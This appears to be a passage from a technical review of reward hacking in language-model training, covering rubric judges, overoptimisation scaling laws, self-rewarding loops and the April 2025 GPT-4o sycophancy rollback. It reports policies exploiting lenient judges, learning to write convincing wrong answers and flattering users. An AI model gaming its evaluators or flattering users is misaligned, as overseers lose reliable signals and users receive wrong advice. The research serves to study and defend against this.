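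The reward models had mixed results. Skywork beat checklists on Arena-Hard and, by a wide margin, on AlpacaEval, but it made the model worse on IFEval and FollowBench. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model obeys explicit constraints, which are easy to turn into checklist items. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use ordinary requests and measure how often the model's answers beat GPT-4's. Much of what makes one answer better than another on these requests is probably hard to write down, but a reward model can learn some of it from examples.

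In early experiments, the checklists also failed to catch policies that sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and suit the context. Fixing the same problem in a reward model would have required new training data.

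But this was a mild test of whether a policy can game a rubric. The judge scored only answer pairs that the policy wrote before training began, so the policy could not learn by trial and error what the judge would accept.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training favoured those that a training judge scored above the average for the 16. Training went through the questions five times, and the model wrote new answers each time.

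They ran the experiment in each field with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers from every stage of training but did not influence the training. In a check beforehand, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, and the weak one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

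Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\, N_t\, J_t}{\sum w\, N_t}$$

where $N_t$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

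Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine under the weak judge, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as it did for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

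The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge, because once real improvement slows, the same number of random mistakes by the judge makes up a larger share of the new credits. Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, are better evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6% by the end. The fall under the weak judge is overoptimisation, though each setting had only one training run.

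The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts, the panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on a measure of agreement, and the strong training judge scored just over 80. So when the panel rejects a credit the strong judge gave, it isn't clear which is right, and some of the 15–28% may be ordinary disagreement. The weak judge scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so the panel's rejections of its credits are more reliable.

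Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by what had gone wrong, using AI models to describe and classify them. They found three kinds of error. One real criterion, which asks an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and so dilutes the blood, can illustrate them all:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass but leaves out the dilution, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
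- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The answer says only that pregnancy dilutes the blood, and the judge fills in the reason itself.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that pregnancy changes the blood, and the judge accepts it because the topic is right.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should therefore help with any judge, though it wouldn't reduce the other errors.

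Running the panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as training succeeds, because the policy increasingly answers as if it had seen the rubric. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's scores were still at or near their highest when training ended, so they didn't show when to stop.

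### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Even with a strong judge, higher rubric scores don't necessarily mean better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

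Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the longer answers contained more claims, more of which were false.

The rubrics rewarded this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and under 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false statement a bad one might contain. HealthBench's rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, and the trained policy lost 0.24 points of overall quality on its questions, compared with 1.02 on the other questions. The smaller loss fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the questions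 also differ.

The judges without rubrics still had criteria, however. They were prompted to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to pay special attention to false claims. The experiment therefore compared a long list of specific criteria with a short list of general ones. A user who wants every relevant fact might prefer the long list, but probably wouldn't want the extra errors.

### When small points outweigh the main one

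*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal in medical advice and offers a different explanation. It trained the model Qwen3-4B against medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set is specific to each conversation, resembles the training rubrics, and measures what the paper calls coverage. The second is a small set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that was not used in training. It measures appropriateness, the paper's term for whether the answer gets the main decision right for that user.

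Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that an answer shouldn't bury a referral in long text. In another case, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum. In a rubric with 30 equal criteria, an answer that misses the decision to send someone to hospital loses 3.3% of the score, but can make up the loss with a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. To test this before any training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key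 recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Anyone with a rubric and a judge can run this check, and it costs far less than a training run.

Other explanations fit the results less well. Cutting the answers' length by 42% left appropriateness at 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria and making some smaller weight changes left it at 25.3. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model brought it back to 49.3, but only because the policy then learned little.

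The size of the fall depends on which model judges the answers. It was 28 points when measured with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other, though less well on complex answers. It was only 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge. The effect also varies by subject. The same kind of training lowered a general measure of appropriateness in science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing.

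### Three attempts at repair

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a protocol-level rubric as the fix. Before training, a model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. The policy earns a group's points only if its answer meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the group's points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, whatever else the answer contains.

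Under the grouped rule, learning to meet an easy criterion adds little reward unless the policy often meets the others in its group. Suppose a group of three criteria carries 40% of the maximum reward. Under a plain sum with equal weights, each criterion adds about 13%, however the answer does on the other two. Under the grouped rule, if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, independently, then going from never meeting the third to always meeting it raises the expected reward by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32% of the maximum. If the policy meets each of the other two only 20% of the time, the gain is 1.6%.

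Protocol-level rubrics raised coverage from 32.1 to 35.0 and appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, which is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points still add up across groups, and the answers are still three times as long as the untrained model's. The grouping may not matter much, because a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did about as well, with 34.9 for coverage and 36.7 for appropriateness.

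A further experiment suggests that incomplete rubrics are also a cause, as Mahmoud and colleagues argued. It added one criterion to every ordinary rubric, that the answer should stay on the question and suit the person asking, and appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. With the same criterion added to the protocol-level rubrics, appropriateness rose to 43.1. The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so the gain comes partly from training on what the test measures. Still, the two changes together recovered more than either did alone.

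*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria and the way their scores are added up, but makes the target less predictable by ignoring a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%. The judge scores all answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look "well-organized", then raises the score only some of the time.

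They trained models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the models on other benchmarks. With no criteria dropped, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% late in training. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4%. In medicine, dropping criteria raised the late-training average by at most three points at any model size. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most.

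So dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a policy ten points better than the late average with dropout. Finding the peak requires a judge that costs 20 times as much as the training judge, or a cheaper signal such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because if two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved late scores further in both fields and at every size. Dropout of any kind can't make up for a criterion missing from the list.

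*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding missing criteria before training. In one of its examples, a model writes a rubric for a question about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the method, one AI agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another agent then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still there. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

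Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the agent only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers in full. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

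Those comparisons measured win rates and general quality scores, but not how often the policies exploited the rubric. The repairs also end before training starts, so a policy that writes many thousands of answers may find gaps that a few rounds of attack missed. Some other methods therefore rewrite the rubric during training or add to it from stored cases, but then the list is no longer fixed.

### When somebody edits the rubric

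People revise rubrics to clear up an ambiguity or close a gap, and each revision can cause drift. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural-looking edits to a rubric can pass a benchmark check and still shift a judge's preferences on other kinds of prompts. The judge's accuracy on those prompts fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. An anchor set for a rubric should therefore include every kind of prompt the rubric will be used for, not only the kind used to revise it.

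Rewording a judge's instructions or rubric can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can agree well with people on average and still reverse its verdict on individual answers when its instructions are rephrased. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared grading methods on original, reordered and paraphrased versions of the same rubrics. Scores tended to shift more with methods that gave the judge the rubric text directly than with one that first converted it into a locked scoring specification. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics.

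Judges can also ignore a change that should alter their verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the answers the same. The verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since a small model wrote them. Some verdicts should also have stayed the same, because an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But the rates are low enough to suggest that judges often grade their general impression of an answer and pay little attention to the criterion.

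Teams often check a revised rubric by seeing whether AI judges agree with each other more often. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other, but not with people. Only human labels can show whether a clearer rubric has made the grades more accurate.

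## Reward models, frozen and refreshed

As a policy trains, its answers become less like the ones a frozen reward model learned from. Developers can stop training the policy before this does harm, or refresh the reward model with comparisons of newer answers. Either way, it helps to know when a frozen reward model does harm, and how much.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring the harm directly would require expensive human ratings of the policy's answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used these scores to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels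 and served as proxies. The researchers then used a proxy to improve a policy's answers, and scored the results with the gold model without letting those scores influence the answers.

The proxy was applied in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to each prompt from an unchanged policy and selects the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy scores to update the policy itself.

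To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The average is over the new policy's answers. If the policy has not changed, the divergence is 0. If every answer the new policy gives is 7.4 times as probable as before, the divergence is 2, because $\ln 7.4 \approx 2$. The distance $d$ in the results below is the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a $d$ of 2.4.

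### Where true quality peaks

As $d$ grew, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well, with the starting policy's average set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how much true quality the policy gains as it moves away from the start, and $\beta$ how quickly that gain wears off. Each method has its own values, which also depend on the proxy. The peak is where the slope is zero:

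$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta} \qquad\qquad \alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, true quality peaks near $d = 4.5$, at 1.8 points above the starting policy, and returns to zero near $d = 12.2$. Past that point the trained policy is worse than the untrained one, although its proxy score is higher than ever. The return to zero always comes at $e$, or about 2.7, times the peak distance. In these experiments $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as the one that reached the peak would lose all its gains in true quality.

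Best-of-n sampling is much harder to overdo. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and disappears at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it in an experiment with up to 60,000, and its prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence to produce the same improvement or the same damage.

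### Noise and unfamiliar answers

A proxy can go wrong in two ways, and only one of them explains why true quality falls. The other, simpler problem is random error. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then picking high scores partly picks lucky noise. When quality and noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in true quality. Higher scores still go with higher quality, so picking them would never make true quality fall.

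Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so when the policy writes answers far longer than any in those comparisons. A frozen evaluator becomes stale in this way because training moves the policy to answers that the evaluator scores much less reliably, even though it scores the old answers as well as before.

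Larger proxies gave a later and higher peak. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above would move the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once added nothing.

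Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence, made the policy stop earlier but did not raise its true quality at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

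The experiment measured how far small reward models depart from the large gold model, but the gold model is also a proxy for what people want, and the experiment did not measure that gap. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true quality is

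$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula comes from the fact that the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about any others, so the policy can't do better than pick the best relevant answer among those. The limit on KL divergence restricts the policy in a similar way, and the tighter limit applies. Allowing more divergence than the data can support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

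Adding comparisons therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 24%.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could produce. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that the score rises slowly as comparisons are added. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed a third of the preferences. However, they only selected or reweighted answers from the starting model and did not train a policy.

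The theory also assumes that researchers choose which pairs to compare without any knowledge of which answers are good. Refreshing a reward model breaks this assumption, because the new comparisons come from a policy already trained to get high scores. A thousand comparisons of the policy's current answers could improve the reward model more than a thousand more comparisons of its old ones.

### Refreshing the reward model in rounds

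In each round of iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare the current policy's answers, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and the policy trains using the new reward model's scores.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the total gain is

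$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of refreshing. In the earlier example, splitting a distance of 4.5 into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. The term contains $\beta$ but not $\alpha$, so refreshing makes up for stale scores but not for ordinary noise. Taken literally, the formula also implies that every round could add another 1.8 points forever, but Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

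In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, main reward models with 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion in place of people. In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero even at high divergence. But improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version tested.

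Reward models did best when trained on the comparisons from all rounds, and worse when trained on only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the newest, at least with small models. But with reward models of 160 million parameters, combining them worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Refreshing the reward model doesn't by itself repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, early damage persisted, and average true quality never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then, the answers had probably become too uniform to include good ones that a better reward model could reinforce. Restarting from the original model every round avoided this but required repeating the training.

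Refreshing the reward model also introduces drift, because scores from different reward models aren't comparable. Wolf and colleagues could track progress because their gold model stayed the same. A company has no gold model, so it would need an anchor set instead.

Some developers refresh the reward model at every training step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, using a program that compares final answers with the correct ones. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions that the program accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right ones, because it often failed to find the answer in an unusual layout. *Cooper* therefore relied on the program only when it accepted a solution. At each step, the reward model learned to score an accepted solution above a version of it that another model had deliberately made incorrect. The policy's accuracy on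 MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, held steady with the refreshed reward model, but with a frozen one it fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120.

### Evaluators that follow the policy

The same idea applies to rubrics. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* trains a model to write criteria after seeing several of the policy's current answers to a prompt. A frozen judge then marks whether each answer meets each criterion.

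The criteria writer earns a reward for criteria that separate the answers. If a share $\bar v$ of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is $\bar v(1-\bar v)$, so a criterion met by four answers out of eight earns 0.25 and one met by all eight earns nothing. But a criterion and its opposite, such as "cites a source" and "cites no source", earn the same reward, even though only one of them identifies the better answers. The writer therefore also learns from a fixed collection of prompts, each with seven answers already ranked by quality, and its criteria have to reproduce that ranking.

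The researchers tested whether the evaluator needs updating as the policy improves. They trained the evaluator on the original policy's answers, then used its scores to train the policy. Next, they trained the evaluator again, either on the improved policy's answers or on more answers from the original policy. The evaluator gained more from the improved policy's answers, and further training on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse. The policy improved more on all four writing and conversation benchmarks when trained with the updated evaluator than with the old one.

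Removing the ranked answers lowered the evaluator's average accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.9%, whereas removing the reward for separating answers lowered it to 52.7%. The first result is limited evidence that outside rankings hardly matter, because the test covered answers from a single policy and the criteria writer started as a capable language model that could already roughly recognize a good answer. Without rankings to correct it, small errors in direction could build up over many rounds.

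The developers now use a model trained this way to answer all queries in the AI search feature of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In a live comparison, people searched more and stayed longer with this model than with the previous one. These are signs of engagement and don't directly show whether the answers were more accurate.

Adding criteria can't fix every scoring fault, because an answer that loses points for invented statistics can still regain those points on other criteria. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the whole scoring procedure change, including how the criteria turn into points and how the points add up. Every five training steps, an AI agent checks the policy's recent answers and their scores for a fault in the scoring and drafts several possible repairs. The system rescores the same answers with each version and keeps a repair only if it corrects the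 fault without disturbing scores that were already sound.

They trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on writing and role-play, and compared this method with two kinds of fixed rubric and two methods that adapt only the criteria. Three AI judges rated quality. A separate audit counted answers that used known tricks, and the agent never saw the audit's categories.

| Reward during training | Writing quality | Answers with tricks | Role-play quality | Answers with tricks |
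|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria written for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

In writing, EvoRS leads in quality by only half a point, and its reduction in tricks is more convincing. In role-play, every other method left the policy slightly worse than before training, while EvoRS raised its score by almost five points.

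The most informative test used the final scoring procedure from the start of training and kept it fixed. If EvoRS had only found a better rubric, this should have worked at least as well. Instead, role-play quality was 60.6, slightly below the starting policy's score. The final procedure probably corrects faults that only a late-stage policy has and lacks the distinctions that help an early one.

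### Loops without outside evidence

In all of these systems, something other than the policy corrects the evaluator: a gold model, an answer key, a set of ranked answers or a larger judge. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and an evaluator that adapt only to each other often preserve their blind spots. Several experiments have tested the extreme case, in which a model learns from its own verdicts.

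Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had one model answer school mathematics questions, judge whether its answers were correct, and train to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, according to a hidden answer key, went from 21% to 20%.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so it might just have become a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this by having the model from before the training judge the wrong answers on a smaller set of questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the first round and 89% of those from the next, so the answers had become more convincing. They also convinced models that had played no part in the training. Google's Gemma accepted 76% of the wrong answers before and 92% after, and a panel that required three different models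 to agree still accepted 55%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the gap between verdicts and truth did not grow, and accuracy rose by three points.

The gap was so large partly because the policy was so often wrong. Zhou had made it answer without showing its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. If a policy is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the share accepted exceeds the share correct by

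$$a t + (1-a) f - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a$$

At 21% accuracy, the gap can be at most 79 points, and it reached 74. When the policy could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was about 9 points.

Zhou also found that a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers if it must commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge that saw the proposed answer accepted 71.9% of wrong ones, even when told to work out the answer again. The same model accepted 1.2% when it had to commit first. Used as the reward, this method also kept wrong answers from getting through during training. It requires a judge that can solve the problem and a question with one right answer.

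Agreement is another common substitute for an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the model to give its most probable answer every time. Suppose 45% of its answers to a question are 12 and 35% are 15, the correct answer. Training will raise the share of 12s to 100%. On questions where the most common answer is right, the same process removes the remaining errors, so accuracy can rise at first, but it can't exceed the share of questions where the model's most common answer was right before training.

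Such loops can also collapse in practice. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared three self-rewarding methods on two sets of mathematics problems, and all three collapsed on both. A variant that used the model's answers to a reworded question as the standard for the original stayed stable on one set and collapsed on the other. Only a version whose standard did not come directly from the model being trained stayed stable on both.

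That version had no answer key either, so keeping the evaluator separate from the policy seems to help even without one. This separation may be why EvoRS didn't collapse. Its scoring procedure changed, but the 27-billion-parameter model that applied the criteria never learned from the policy. But separation has limits, as the errors that fooled Zhou's other judges show.

Giving an evaluator the true answers to a small share of questions can keep a model from gaming it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded for getting an evaluator to answer "yes" to questions such as whether a solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first and then fell sharply, while the reward kept rising. When the evaluator had the true answer for just 1% of the training questions, accuracy did not collapse. One plausible reason is that the model couldn't distinguish these questions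 from the rest, so a general tendency to write persuasive wrong answers no longer increased its reward.

### A frozen judge that stayed close to the truth

Some frozen evaluators stay reliable throughout a training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics, with a frozen 26-billion-parameter judge as the only source of reward. The judge read each solution and gave a probability that the final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. Before training, they adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, so that about 80% of the solutions rated 0.8 would be correct.

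They checked all 25,600 solutions that the policy wrote during training against the answer key. Throughout the 100 steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true share of correct answers, whereas an overoptimised reward would have climbed above it. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on random rewards.

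Several features of the setup made this possible. The judge had to answer a narrow question with a definite answer, so a longer or more polite solution earned no extra reward unless it was also more likely to be right. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy and could presumably solve many of the problems itself. The policy was already right most of the time on problems of this kind, so there were fewer wrong answers to exploit, as in Zhou's step-by-step experiment.

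Adjusting the probabilities probably matters less than the paper's title suggests. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tried a more conventional judge, built on the same model and adjusted with the same labels. Its probabilities were about twice as far from the truth, but that gap didn't widen much during training either, and the policy trained with it reached 75.5%. Each reward was used in only one training run, so the difference between the two policies could be due to chance.

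The run was also short. The frozen reward model that Hong and colleagues tested also scored mathematics and had the correct answers to compare with. It still failed, but not until around step 120. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but 100 good steps can't rule out a later collapse.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were right. The share of wrong answers it accepted did not grow during training, so the policy wasn't learning to exploit it. But the reward separated good work from bad less clearly, and accuracy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key. The judge was also less reliable on code, where only 74% of the programs it rated above 0.9 were correct. A model that reads a program without running it can easily miss an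 unusual input that makes the program fail. Readjusting the probabilities with 100 labelled programs cut their average error from 14 points to 9.

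## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings as a training signal

A company with a popular chatbot gets ratings for free, because users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the reward it used to train GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had checked it with fixed tests, expert testers and a trial on real users before releasing it.

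Researchers call this fault sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, a preference or the user's opinion of themselves when it should correct, qualify or resist it. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count, so a grader can't recognise sycophancy without knowing whether the user was right.

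### From release to rollback

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model praised people too much, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

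OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, from 2 May, is more complicated and less certain.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weights given to these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and brought in fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

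A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the total reward favours the frank answer by 0.7 points. After training under the standard objective with $\beta = 0.25$, flattering answers make up 6% of the total. Now suppose three changes each reduce the frank answer's lead by 0.3 points. One change alone raises the flattering share to 17%, but all three together raise it to 69%. A developer who tests the changes one at a time would miss most of the effect.

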